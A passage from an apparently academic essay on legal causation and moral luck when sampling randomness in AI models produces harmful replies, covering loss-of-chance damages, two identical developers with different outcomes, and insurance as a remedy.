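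If the provider kept the random number, the court can determine what each user would have received at a temperature of 0.9. A user whose number was 0.97 would still have received "Sure" and loses the case, while a user whose number was 0.96 would have received a refusal and wins. This agrees with Halpern and Pearl's definition when the analyst holds the actual number fixed. Without the number, the law differs from Fenton-Glynn's account, because the court may agree that sampling at 1 rather than 0.9 raised the chance of harm and still award nothing.

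The doctrine of loss of a chance narrows this gap by letting courts award partial compensation for an increased risk. Suppose each harm costs $100,000. Sampling at 1 instead of 0.9 adds 0.011 to the harm rate, or $1,100 per request. The developer pays nothing if courts award nothing, and an average of $5,200 per request if they award every harmed user the full amount. If they award each harmed user 21 percent, the developer pays about $1,100 per request, which is the cost of the risk it added. Herbosch writes that courts mainly use such doctrines in medical malpractice cases and argues for extending them to AI.

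Resampling can't answer every causal question a court might ask. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that carelessly skips a safety test. The claimant must show that the test would have led the company to change or delay the release, which depends on its managers rather than its model. Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules for such questions. In cases about missing warnings, for instance, they may presume that the injured person would have heeded a warning.

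### Two developers and one harmful draw

Suppose two developers ship identical models at the same temperature. Each model gives a harmful reply to one request in a million on average, and each answers a million requests. Each developer then has a 63 percent chance of at least one harmful reply, and the chance that exactly one of them harms somebody is 47 percent. If both were careless, that developer may owe large damages while the other owes nothing.

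Most people believe we should blame others only for what they control, yet we also blame them for results they don't control. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this problem moral luck in a pair of papers in 1976. In one of Nagel's examples, a truck driver neglects to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, we blame him for the child's death, but otherwise we blame him only for neglecting his brakes.

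The two developers arguably deserve the same judgment because they made the same decision with the same information. Only the random numbers differed, and neither developer chose those. David Lewis wrote that punishing successful crimes more severely than failed attempts is like a lottery, because the offender's punishment depends partly on chance, as the victim's fate did. He thought such a lottery might not be unjust, but the difference between the developers still comes from luck.

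A bad result is often evidence of a bad decision, but not here, because we already know that the models are identical. Nagel raises a more serious worry, that if we ignore luck in results, consistency seems to require ignoring luck in circumstances and character too, and eventually there may be nothing left to judge. For example, a developer's harm rate depends partly on which prompts its users happen to send. We could judge developers by the risks they could have known about at release, but what they could have known also depends partly on luck.

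The case for judging by outcomes starts with the victim, who has a complaint only against the developer whose model caused the harm. Williams described a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think less of him if he felt only what a bystander feels. Similarly, if a developer told a bereaved family that its competitor had taken the same risk, that response would be inadequate, even if true. The legal scholar Tony Honoré added an argument from fairness: people take the credit when their gambles turn out well, so they should also take responsibility when they turn out badly.

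These arguments support apology and compensation better than they support extra blame. Michael Zimmerman distinguishes how much blame someone deserves from how many things they are to blame for. On that view, the unlucky developer is to blame for one more thing, the harm, but deserves no more blame than the other developer. Herbosch suggests mandatory insurance for some AI systems. If premiums depended on the harm rate, the two developers would pay the same regardless of luck, and the victim would still receive compensation. The apology would still have to come from the developer whose model caused the harm.

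The difference in outcomes also shrinks as the number of requests grows. If each model answered 100 million requests instead of one million, each developer could expect about 100 harmful replies, give or take ten. Luck would then affect mainly who received them and how badly those people were hurt.
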